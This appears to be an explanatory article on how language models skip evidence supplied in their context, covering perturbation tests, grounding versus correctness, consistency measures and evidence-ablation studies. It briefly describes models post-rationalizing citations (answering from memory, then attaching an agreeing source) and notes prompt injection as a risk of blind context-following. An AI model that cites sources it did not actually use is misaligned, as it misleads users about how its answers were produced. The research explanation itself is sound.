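# Contextual perturbations and skipped evidence in language model reasoning

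## How a language model can skip evidence it has been given

Skipped evidence is information that a language model had available when it answered a question but that had no effect on its answer. A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. People often give a model a question along with material that settles it, such as a contract, a page of search results or a folder of files. The model may answer from that material or from what it retained in training, and the reader often cannot tell which. Researchers test this with contextual perturbations, which are controlled changes to the supplied text. For example, they may delete the sentence that holds the answer and check whether the model's answer changes.

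Suppose a company's staff handbook contains the sentence "Full-time staff receive 23 days of paid leave a year." An employee gives a model the handbook and asks how much paid leave full-time staff get. Without the handbook, the model would answer 25, because its training text makes that the most likely figure. Its answer therefore indicates whether it used the handbook (23) or its memory (25).

### Two sources for one answer

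The context is all the text a model receives with a request, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and search results. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for software engineers from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines it as the set of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) present when the model generates its output. Usually only a small part of the context bears on the question, and that part is the evidence. In the example, the whole handbook is context, and one sentence in it is the evidence.

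Parametric knowledge is what the model remembers from training, stored in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, explains that developers supply context because the knowledge in the weights is incomplete and goes out of date, and retraining is expensive. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, also distinguish parametric from contextual knowledge, but concede that "knowledge" may be too human a word for a network that predicts tokens. They worry that the two are entangled, because a model gives one answer without indicating whether it came from the weights or the context.

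A language model keeps its memory from training even when it is given text to read. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way of supplying that text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design in which a retriever converts the question into a list of numbers, compares it with lists representing millions of short Wikipedia passages, and picks the closest matches. A generator then receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. People can inspect the passages and replace them when the facts change, which they cannot easily do with a model's weights. But the generator is itself a trained language model with its own memory. Researchers call answering from that memory alone "closed-book", and a model's closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it gets right without the evidence.

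A plain RAG system puts the passages into the context whether or not the model asks for them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines agents as systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, unlike workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance. An agent can search, open files and run programs. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of its actions, the tool results and the final answer. Many agents start with only a list of file names or links and load the contents when they seem useful, which saves space in the context. The handbook can therefore be available to an agent for an entire task without any of it entering the context.

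### What a reliable reader does

A model that reads reliably meets two requirements. Its answer changes when the relevant evidence changes, and its answer stays the same when only irrelevant text changes. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, call the two properties controllability and robustness, and derive them from an order of priority: relevant context first, then the model's memory, then irrelevant context. They also write the target as a pair of equations. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after the training they propose, q the question and c the context. Then

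- M′(c + q) = a, if the context logically implies the answer a;
- M′(c + q) = M(q), if it does not.

The second line requires the trained model to answer as the original model would with no context. The model isn't given any indication of which line applies, so it has to infer from the question and the text whether the text is relevant.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A program that always returned 25 would be useless, but it would be robust, since no irrelevant page could change its answer. A program that copied the first number before the word "days" would follow every edit to the leave sentence until someone inserted a page about a 30-day notice period.

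Li and colleagues would count that notice-period page as irrelevant, even though it concerns the terms of employment, because they treat text as relevant only if it implies an answer to the question. They call irrelevant text "easy" when it is about something else, such as the canteen menu, and "hard" when it concerns the same subject or people but doesn't imply an answer, such as a page on leave for part-time staff.

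The handbook can now go through four changes.

Suppose first that an editor replaces 23 with 27. A reliable reader answers 27 rather than 25, because the question is about this employer and 25 was only a guess about employers in general.

Some edits change the text but leave the evidence intact. The answer should still be 23 if someone surrounds the original sentence with forty pages on fire drills, expenses and parking, moves it to another chapter, or changes "23" to "twenty-three".

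Deleting the sentence is harder to judge, because researchers disagree about what the model should do next. Under the equations of Li and colleagues, it should fall back on its memory and answer 25. Neeman and colleagues instead want the answer drawn from the context to be "unanswerable" when the context is empty or unrelated. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses a paired test with the same expectation, in which the model should answer when the context is sufficient and abstain, or decline to answer, when it is not. For automated fact-checking, Deng, Cao and colleagues argue in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) that a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" should change to "not enough information" when its evidence is removed. The right behavior depends on what the user wants. Falling back on memory can be helpful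 for a general-knowledge question, but abstention is clearly better for a question about one company's leave policy, because general knowledge doesn't include that company's figure. A reliable model would say that the handbook gives no number, and if it mentioned 25 at all, it would say that the figure is common elsewhere.

In the final case, the intact handbook is in a folder, and an agent is given the question and the list of files. A reliable agent notices the file, opens it, finds the sentence and answers 23. If the file will not open, it reports that instead of answering 25.

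### Three forms of skipped evidence

An answer of 25, with the sentence about 23 days available, can come about in three ways.

A language model agent can skip evidence by never opening the document that contains it. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, describe agents that run a search, receive short previews of the results and answer without reading any passage in full. They call this a pre-evidence procedural failure. Its simplest form is the "no-read final", a final answer given after zero reading actions. They distinguish it from errors made after reading at least some of the needed evidence, because an agent that stops too early needs a rule that makes it read, while one that reads and still errs may need better reasoning. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) labels a wrong answer "exposed but not inspected" when the right document appeared in the agent's search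 results but the agent never opened it. Both classifications rely on logged actions, so this form of skipping is the easiest to observe.

Alternatively, the sentence may be in the prompt but have no effect on the answer. The model processes the whole handbook and gives the same answer it would have given without it. In a transformer, the usual architecture, every token can draw on the tokens before it. The sentence about leave therefore enters the computation, but it may not change the answer, and 25 may remain the most likely continuation.

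In the remaining form, the model reads the sentence but answers from memory instead. It might mention 23 days in its written reasoning, add that 25 is standard, and settle on 25. This is a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge. Surveys use the term more broadly, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats their three categories: context-memory conflict, the case described above; inter-context conflict, where two supplied texts disagree; and intra-memory conflict, where the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded.

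Nobody can distinguish these cases by the answer alone, since the employee sees 25 every time. A trajectory shows whether the agent opened the file. To tell whether the sentence had no effect or the model's memory overrode it, we need further evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or measurements of its internal activity, and neither is fully reliable. Inconsistent answers can also be a symptom of skipping, because a model that uses the handbook on some attempts and misses it on others will sometimes answer 23 and sometimes 25.

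The literature has no single name for these failures. Augenstein uses the term "context utilisation", which covers success as well as failure. Many authors use "faithfulness", which has at least two meanings. *GRACE* (2026) calls a reasoning step context-faithful if the supplied references state or logically imply its claims, and distinguishes this from process faithfulness, which means that the step reflects the model's actual internal reasoning. A step could have either property without the other.

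The related term "silent evidence loss" comes from *SELD* (2026), which is about programs that shorten a text before a model reads it. In its example, two models answer "the right" when given the full text of a guide. After the shortening removes the key evidence, one model switches to "the left", but the other still answers "the right" because that is its default. Anyone who checked only the model that kept its answer would conclude that the shortening had done no harm. Neither model skipped the evidence, since it was already gone, but the example shows why the handbook's 23 has to differ from the model's 25. If the model's memory had also favoured 23, it would have given the same answer with the sentence, without it, or without opening the file.

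### Correct, supported and grounded answers

A model's memory can agree with the text it is given, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the text. Deng and colleagues make this point about fact-checking, where high accuracy alone does not show whether a model relied on the evidence or recalled a memorised fact. Three properties of an answer therefore need separating. An answer is correct if it matches the facts, supported if the supplied text backs it up, and grounded if the text supports it and the model produced it because of the text. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, cite an intuitive test for support, which is whether one could truthfully put "According to" and the name of the source in front of the statement.

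The last property is causal. Worledge and colleagues separate corroborative attribution, which finds a source that agrees with an output, from contributive attribution, which finds a source that helped produce it. They apply the second mainly to training data, but the same distinction holds for a document in the context. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, apply it to citations. They call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital already has "Berlin" in memory, so it can answer first and then attach a document that agrees. They call this post-rationalization. The resulting citation is accurate and looks identical to one the model found by reading.

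In the handbook example the combinations run as follows, with 23 as the true entitlement except where the table states otherwise.

| What happens | Correct | Supported | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers 23 because of the handbook sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Another model, whose memory favours 23, answers 23 without using the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| The sentence is missing and that other model answers 23 anyway | yes | no | no |
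| The company has raised leave to 27, the handbook still has 23, and the model answers 23 because of it | no | yes | yes |
| The handbook has 23 and the model answers 25 from memory | no | no | no |

Context can also influence an answer without supporting it. If a page about a 25-day deadline for expense claims leads the model to answer that staff get 25 days of leave, the answer is not grounded, because the page is not evidence about leave.

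### When the text should not win

The outdated handbook in the table shows that a grounded answer can be false. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, therefore ask for "situated faithfulness", which means that a model answers correctly whether the supplied text is right or wrong. To do this, the model must weigh its confidence in the text against its confidence in its own memory. They score situated faithfulness as the average of the model's accuracy with true contexts and its accuracy with false ones. Accuracy with false contexts cannot exceed the model's closed-book accuracy, because a false text does not help with a question the model could not already answer.

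That ceiling limits how much distrust can achieve. If a misprint gave staff 230 days of leave, a model could tell from general knowledge that the figure was probably wrong, and a good answer would report the figure and question it. If the misprint were 27, the model could not detect it from memory. The document is usually the best source available for private facts of this kind, even though it may contain errors, and a model that answered 25 instead would almost certainly be wrong.

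The user's question can also require the model's own knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, sort tasks by the knowledge they require. "How much leave does the handbook give?" requires only the context. "How much leave do employers usually give?" requires the model's own knowledge, even with the handbook attached, and a model that answered with the handbook's figure of 23 would be wrong. The handbook sentence is not evidence for that question, so a model that ignores it has not skipped evidence. "Is our leave below average?" requires both the handbook's figure and the usual one. Sun and colleagues also warn that training a model to follow its context blindly makes it an easier target for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document that the model will read.

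When the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge disagree and neither is plainly wrong, the model can report both answers separately, as Neeman and colleagues propose. The employee would learn that the handbook gives 23 days and that the model would otherwise have answered 25, and could ask the personnel office which applies. General rules for when the text should prevail are harder to find, and Augenstein counts this among the questions that researchers have not explored enough.

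## What inconsistent answers show about skipped evidence

Skipping evidence can make a language model's answers more or less consistent than they should be. In the handbook example, suppose the model skips the handbook and answers from memory. If training left it with a strong preference for 25 days of leave, it will answer 25 on every run, even after an editor changes the handbook's figure. If training left no clear favourite, it may answer 25 on one run, 20 on the next and 28 after that, even though the handbook hasn't changed. We therefore can't infer much about skipped evidence from a count of inconsistent answers until we know something about what the model remembers from training.

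### Estimating how often a model uses its evidence

Suppose that a model uses the evidence with probability u, and that it always answers correctly when it does. The rest of the time it answers from memory, which is right with probability p. With the evidence in the context, then,

- accuracy = u + (1 − u)p.

Without the evidence the model has only its memory, so p is its closed-book accuracy. The evidence lift is the accuracy with the evidence minus the closed-book accuracy on the same questions, which comes to u(1 − p). Rearranging gives

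- u = evidence lift / (1 − p).

The denominator is the share of questions that memory gets wrong. Those are the only questions on which reading can raise the score.

A model that scores 90% with the evidence and 60% without it has gained 30 of a possible 40 points, so u is 0.75. It skipped the evidence on 25% of the questions, but only 10% of its answers are wrong, because it answered the other 15% correctly from memory. The text supports those correct answers, but they are not grounded in it.

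Running the same questions twice shows how often one run is right and the other wrong. Assume the skipping always falls on the same quarter of the questions. If the model draws its remembered answers at random on each run, two runs disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of that quarter, or 12% of all questions. If each remembered answer is fixed, two runs never disagree. The skipping might also fall on different questions from run to run, which produces disagreement even when the remembered answers are fixed.

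| | Each remembered answer is fixed | Memory is sampled afresh on each run |
|---|---|---|
| The model skips the same quarter of questions every time | 0% | 12% |
| The model skips a different quarter each time | 15% | 18% |

In all four cells, the model has 90% accuracy and 60% closed-book accuracy, and it skips a quarter of its evidence. The same amount of skipping is therefore compatible with inconsistency anywhere from 0% to 18%.

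The measured instability also depends on how it is counted. If the wrong answers also differ from one another, the 12% can rise to 16%. If a tester makes twenty runs instead of two and calls a question unstable when any answer differs, nearly all of the quarter of questions where the model skips the evidence become unstable, and the same model scores 25%. A tester can tell which column applies by repeating the closed-book test. Two closed-book runs would disagree on 48% of all questions if the model sampled a new answer from memory each time, and on none if its remembered answers were fixed.

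### Where the estimate goes wrong

The simple formula requires that a model that uses the evidence always answers correctly. Real models misread tables and make arithmetic mistakes, and these errors make the formula overstate skipping. If a model that uses the evidence is right with probability r, the formula becomes u = evidence lift / (r − p). With r at 0.9 and the same scores as before, u is 1, which means the model never skipped the evidence and all its errors were mistakes in using it.

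It also assumes that skipping is unrelated to what the model remembers, which can cause an error in the opposite direction. If reading is again perfect and memories are fixed, the 10% of wrong answers must come from questions where the model skipped the evidence and remembered wrongly. But accuracy can't show how often the model skipped the evidence on the 60% of questions that memory gets right, because it would answer them correctly either way. The skipped share could therefore be anything from 10% to 70%. It would be near the top of that range if the model skips mainly when it is sure, and is usually sure when it is right.

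A closed-book test may also misjudge the memory that a model falls back on when it has a document but skips the sentence that matters, because memory may not work the same way when the model has text to read. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron, Gemma and gpt-oss families their own earlier closed-book answers as hints. Among replies that committed to an answer, models given no evidence repeated the earlier answer 84% of the time when the hint was hedged and 95% when it was confident. These rates suggest a largely fixed memory, although the hint itself encourages repetition. Under the confident hint, repetition fell to 82% when the study added text on the right topic that did not contain the answer, and to 53% when it added partial evidence.

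The formula is also sensitive to small changes in score when the model can answer most questions from memory. At 95% closed-book accuracy, a score of 98% with the evidence gives u = 0.6 and a score of 99% gives u = 0.8, so one more correct answer in a hundred raises the estimate by 0.2. The formula works best on questions the model cannot answer unaided, where p is close to zero and u is close to the accuracy with the evidence.

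The same arithmetic gives a reason to prefer replacing the evidence over deleting it. When the evidence is deleted, a model with fixed memories changes its answer only where it had been reading the evidence and its memory is wrong, which is 0.75 × 0.4 = 30% of questions. The other 70% of answers stay the same, although the model skipped the evidence on only 25% of questions. Replacing the evidence with a different value that memory does not favour changes the answer on the full 75%. A replacement test therefore measures u without knowing p, provided that the unfamiliar value does not itself make the model more inclined to trust its memory.

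### Asking the same question again

The evidence about which column of the table current models belong in is indirect, but several of them answer very consistently even when nothing in the context settles the answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave models a profile of a survey respondent and had them predict that person's replies, ten times each at a low temperature. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.) A profile does not determine an opinion, so the model has to guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash still repeated their guesses with agreement scores of 0.97 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent, scoring 0.60 on one survey question and 0.77 on another.

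Repeating a request also doesn't show whether the answer makes sense. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) had models estimate the probability that a statement was true and, separately, the probability that it was false. With evidence in view, a Qwen model gave the same reply in all 80 draws of each request. A Llama model varied, but averaging over its draws only reduced the gap between its two estimates and a coherent pair from 0.184 to 0.168. The incoherence was systematic, and rerunning the requests would not have exposed it. Changing the order of the evidence could also shift the models' estimates, though it added no information.

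Skipped evidence is only one possible cause of inconsistent answers. In a system that searches for its evidence, the evidence may also differ between runs. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) repeated a retrieval process three times on 108 questions at temperature zero, which should remove chance. Any two runs selected different sets of passages on 1% to 8% of the questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found a larger effect with live web search, which raised inconsistency in three of the four conditions tested. On BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, the share of inconsistent answers rose from 14.7% to 21.2% in the chat interface and from 13.1% to 19.2% through the programming interface. On SafetyBench, it doubled from 6.4% to 12.8% through the programming interface but fell in the chat interface. The searches may have returned different pages each time, in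 which case a changed answer could be a sign that the model was using its evidence.

The question itself can also cause answers to vary. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about one scientific paper in eight runs. No single run stood out, but consistency varied widely between questions. Answers were consistent when they pointed to a specific passage and inconsistent when they had to explain why the paper's authors did something. The study measured consistency by similarity of wording, so some of the inconsistent answers may have had the same meaning.

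### Probity: instability when the evidence is missing

In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) made the most direct attempt to connect instability with missing evidence, although the original aim was to measure how often a model changes its answer about a financial document. Alam's benchmark, Probity, has 470 items, each pairing a venture-financing filing with a question about one provision, such as the share of a company that an investor will own after a funding round. Twelve model configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and two versions of a very small model, Gemma 3 1B, answered every item twenty times at a temperature of 0.7. An item counts as unstable for a model if the model's twenty answers are not all the same.

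The models saw only an excerpt of each filing, while the person who wrote the answer key had read the whole document. Alam checked whether the key's supporting quotation was in the excerpt. The check flagged 36 items as missing the quotation, and the models' answers were much less stable on those items.

| Items | Number | Unstable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 427 | 8.7% |
| All flagged items | 36 | 25.5% |
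| Flagged: evidence absent from the excerpt | 17 | 33.8% |
| Flagged: answer needs a calculation from figures in the excerpt | 17 | 18.6% |
| Flagged: answer key not traceable to a document | 2 | 12.5% |

The 25.5% instability rate for flagged items combines two kinds of item. In half of the flagged items, the excerpt contained everything the model needed, and the quotation was missing only because the answer was a percentage that the annotator had calculated. Where the evidence was absent, instability was 33.8%. The two 1B configurations inflate all these rates. Without them, instability was 3.6% on the items that passed and 14.4% on the flagged ones.

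The model could not have skipped the evidence in these items because it never received it. Alam tested whether the missing evidence made the model's answers unstable. Ten of the items could be repaired by cutting a new excerpt of the same length that included the missing quotation. Alam specified in advance that an instability rate below 16.1% after the repair would support a causal link. The rate fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, and the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 16.5 points to a rise of 4.9 points. Alam withdrew the causal claim and reported only a correlation.

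Ten items are too few to settle much, and the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable benefit. Still, the repair had made the answer easy to see on all eight items with a numerical answer, and the models kept contradicting themselves. They may have skipped the new evidence, or read it and been confused by the other numbers around it. The flagged items were generally harder, with 72% accuracy against 91% on the rest, and most involved arithmetic. The ten larger configurations were also unstable on the same items about nine times as often as expected by chance, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the questions.

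Probity also contains many frozen errors. On the items that passed the check, models gave the same answer in all twenty runs for 91.3% of model-item pairs, and the correct answer in all twenty for 86.0%. The difference is the 5.3% of pairs where the model gave the same wrong answer every time, which a consistency test would have passed.

### Rewording as a baseline

If a tester deletes the sentence about leave and the answer changes, the missing evidence may not be the cause, because any edit to the text can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. It changed its answer on 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question. So the first figure alone would be misleading evidence of gender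 bias.

Their remedy is to use a paraphrase as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. They measure what fraction of the tokens an edit changes, have another model paraphrase the original while changing about the same fraction, and test whether the edit changes the answers more than the paraphrase does. The fractions need to match because answers change more often as edits get larger. For one question about whether a patient could manage at home, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%.

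Yang and colleagues applied this to MedPerturb, a published set of 100 patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that models react to a patient's gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three treatment questions, five statistical measures and two Llama 3.1 models. Only five tests showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing, all for emotional language on the smaller model. The other 115 don't prove that the edits have no effect, because 100 cases is a small sample and a paraphrase can slightly shift the meaning of a medical description, which makes a further effect harder to detect.

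They also tried a weaker baseline, rerunning the unchanged prompt ten times and checking whether an edit moved the answers more than chance did. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed this test, but 12 of those failed against the paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that relying on reruns alone would produce many false findings.

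Deleting evidence will change the answers of a model that is sensitive to wording, even if the model never used that evidence. The model will therefore look like a more careful reader than it is. If deletion changes 30% of answers and a matched rewording changes 14%, only the 16-point difference suggests that the model used the evidence. This sensitivity is not limited to old or small models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that surface changes to the input reduced accuracy about as much in commercial frontier models as in open models.

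Sensitivity to wording doesn't imply skipped evidence either. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured both in one family of models. Removing a supporting passage lowered the probability of the supported answer in 90% to 97% of cases across model sizes, so the models were using their evidence. Even so, their answers to related versions of a question were inconsistent. Probabilities that should have added up to one were off by an average of 0.25 in the smallest model, compared with 0.04 in a 27-billion-parameter one.

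### Metamorphic testing

Many of these experiments use a method that software engineers devised long before language models. A tester normally needs an oracle, some way of knowing the right output for a given input. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) considers programs for which no practical oracle exists. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But if all the links run both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. A tester who doesn't know the correct distance can still run the program in both directions, and if the two results differ, the program has a fault.

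Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, write such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as an implication. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and a system f,

- Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

A reliable reader must change its answer when the evidence changes and keep it when only irrelevant text changes. Both requirements have the same form: if the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in the relation Rₒ. Testing the first requirement detects freezing, and testing the second detects drift.

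Zhou and colleagues tested only changes that should leave the answer the same. They rewrote logic puzzles into equivalent forms, so that "all birds can fly" might become "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The six models they tested changed their verdicts in between 21% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 29% (DeepSeek Reasoner) of cases, with GPT-5.2 at 27%. These were mostly real failures, since an audit of 360 reported inconsistencies found only five caused by a bad translation or a misread output.

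Their results also include a clear case where a model became more accurate but less consistent. Asking DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original puzzles from 62% to 72%, but violations also rose, from 21% to 29%. The share of cases in which it gave the same wrong answer to both versions fell from 29% to 14%. Some of its consistent errors had given way to inconsistent ones, so a tester who tracked only consistency would have recorded a decline.

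De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, found a similar mismatch between stability and quality. They gave seven models 19 science problems, each in several equivalent forms. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept its score nearly unchanged in 79.6% of cases, but its answers resembled the reference solutions less than those of Hermes-4-70B, which was stable in only 50.7%. The scores measure textual similarity rather than correctness, and 19 problems is a very small sample, so the ranking of models deserves little weight.

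Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, applied both kinds of rule to a retrieval-augmented system built on GPT-5-mini. To find questions the model could answer only from the documents, they asked each question ten times without the documents and dropped any that the model ever got right. They also kept only questions it answered correctly with the documents. In the simple model, this filtering pushes p towards zero. They took 300 questions from each of five collections and made 28,500 altered versions, with typing errors, stray code, shifted passage boundaries, contradictory statements and other changes. If an alteration left the evidence intact, the answer had to stay the same, and declining to answer counted as a failure. If it changed the evidence, the answer had to reflect the change, but the model could also decline to answer.

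Average violation rates for the five collections ranged from 4.9% to 10.2%. Two of the failures show how hard it is to infer a cause from an answer. In one, the system was asked what obstacle a runner called Emily had faced in training. It first answered correctly that she had sprained her ankle, but after the passage boundaries shifted, it named her full-time job. The retriever had fetched a different fragment, so the answer changed even though the model was still using the text it was given. In the other, Kim and colleagues inserted a false statement about a yoga studio's new classes, and the system repeated its old answer word for word. The model more likely followed the original passage over the inserted statement than answered from memory, since the studio is fictional and the model had failed the question without the documents.

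### What a sound test has to control for

A test for skipped evidence starts by confirming that the evidence is in the context. This check is needed because Alam's audit found that even a hand-built benchmark had excerpts missing the crucial passage. A closed-book run, in which the model answers the same questions without the context, then shows how far memory alone could have produced the answers. Repeating that run shows whether the model's answers from memory stay the same.

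Even meaningless additions to a text can change some answers, so an edit to the evidence needs a matched control edit that leaves the evidence intact. If the tester deletes the sentence on leave, the control might delete a sentence of about the same length on sick pay from the same page. Without the control, the tester couldn't tell whether a changed answer came from the missing evidence or from the shorter text or altered layout.

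The tester also has to run the unchanged prompt several times. In the worked example, a model that samples its memory afresh changes its answer to 12% of questions even when the prompt stays the same, so a deletion that changes 12% of answers is no evidence that the deleted text mattered. De Zarzà and colleagues included an unmodified copy of each problem among their variants for this reason. Some researchers try to remove chance instead. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tested 23 models on reworded questions, set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed. These settings reduce variation but don't guarantee identical output from a model running on someone else's servers. Atıl and colleagues, whom Alam cites, found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs under such settings.

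A paraphrase that keeps the evidence but changes as many tokens as the real edit accounts for what reruns miss. If the edit replaces 23 with 27, the paraphrase would be a tiny rewording elsewhere in the sentence, but if the edit removes a whole page, the paraphrase would have to be extensive. Yang and colleagues found very large edits hard to match, and their paraphrases often changed too few tokens.

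Redundant evidence can spoil a test that has all of these controls. If the handbook gives the 23 days again in an appendix, deleting the original sentence should change nothing, and an answer of 23 afterwards is not a sign that the model skipped evidence. Searching for other copies of the number is not enough, because the handbook might say elsewhere that staff choose 18 days themselves and take 5 more when the office closes, which add up to 23. In half of the items that Alam's check flagged, the excerpt did not state the answer but contained every figure needed to compute it. A tester has to remove everything that states or implies the answer, or replace the value consistently wherever it appears.

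Measuring inconsistency also requires deciding whether two answers are the same. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge answers in ordinary prose. When they had it repeat 100 verdicts five times, its verdict varied on six, so a small part of any measured inconsistency may come from the judge. Researchers can then check the whole procedure on cases with an obvious outcome, as Yang and colleagues did. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male, the answers changed in 87% of cases on the smaller Llama model and 96% on the larger one. They also raised the patient's age by a year and asked the same question, and the answers changed no more often than they did under paraphrasing.

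## Experiments that take the evidence away

Researchers were deleting evidence to test reading systems before large language models came into general use. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) took benchmarks that pair a passage with a question about it and trained neural networks on copies with either the passages or the questions scrambled. In one benchmark, a system reads twenty sentences from a children's book and fills in a missing word in the next. A network got 55.7% of the missing verbs right without the story, slightly more than the 52.5% it got with it. On one exercise from bAbI, a set of artificial reading tasks, the question alone gave 91% accuracy, against 93% for the full version. Networks needed the passage much more on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Scrambling the paragraphs cut a score for overlap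 with the right answer from 79 to 4 out of 100.

These results are more informative about the benchmarks than about the systems. Each network learned its task without the passage, so its score shows how many answers a system can learn to guess from the question, not whether a network trained on intact passages would ignore them. A tester can run the same language model with and without the evidence, and doesn't need to retrain it.

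When a question depends on two facts, a subtler failure is to answer correctly without connecting them. Suppose the question is how much leave Maria gets, and one page of the handbook lists her as grade 4 while another gives grade 4 staff 26 days. If the handbook mentions no other grade, a system can answer "26" without using Maria's grade. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) calls this disconnected reasoning. Its test runs the system twice, deleting a different one of the two facts each time, and merges the outputs by a simple rule, such as keeping the answer with the higher score. If the merged output is still right, the system could have answered the original question without connecting the facts.

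### Whether the text is sufficient

A tester who removes evidence has to know whether the remaining text still answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The answer need not be true, so an outdated handbook still counts as sufficient, and testers can apply the label without an answer key.

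Joren and colleagues labelled the items with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. In Musique, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, 55.4% of the items lacked sufficient context, even though the benchmark supplies the passages. A researcher who treated every wrong answer on Musique as a failure to read would blame the models for many gaps in the text.

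The leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Memory is part of the explanation, but many correct answers remained after Joren and colleagues excluded the questions that a model got right without any context. An insufficient passage may supply one fact while memory supplies another, or narrow the options enough for a good guess. Larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary of the study, argues that researchers had been measuring the wrong property by asking whether a text is relevant. For example, a page on part-time leave is relevant to a question about full-time leave but doesn't answer the question.

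### Deleting whatever the model cites

Joren and colleagues sorted contexts that already existed. Deng and colleagues create insufficient ones, by deleting the sentences that a model gives as its reasons. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, uses fact-checking benchmarks, in which a model judges a claim against a numbered list of sentences. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the claim and all the sentences, returns a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and cites the sentences it relied on.
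2. The tester deletes the cited sentences and submits the same claim with the rest.
3. The model gives a new verdict and may cite other sentences, which the tester also deletes.
4. The cycle continues until there have been four rounds of deletion.

Deng and colleagues used only claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. They scored every round against that original label, so a model that depends on its evidence should see its accuracy collapse after the first deletion. If aᵣ is the accuracy after r deletions and gᵣ = aᵣ / a₀ is the fraction of the starting accuracy that remains, the three metrics are:

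- immediate sensitivity = 1 − g₁;
- end-state retention = 1 − g₄;
- ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4.

Immediate sensitivity, ideal offset and, despite its name, end-state retention are all high when the model gives up its verdicts. For example, a model whose accuracy starts at 80% and then goes to 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% has an immediate sensitivity of 50%, an end-state retention of 87.5% and an ideal offset of 80%. The ideal offset uses raw accuracy, so it is also higher for a model that was wrong at the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an ideal offset of 94% on Climate-FEVER partly because it judged only 49% of those claims correctly with all the evidence in place.

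The table gives the three metrics in that order, as percentages, for four models from 2024 and 2025. FEVER contains general claims checked against Wikipedia, and the other benchmarks cover science, climate and COVID-19.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 / 78 / 71 | 63 / 99 / 87 | 75 / 97 / 93 | 66 / 97 / 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75 / 98 / 91 | 76 / 98 / 92 | 74 / 97 / 94 | 71 / 96 / 89 |
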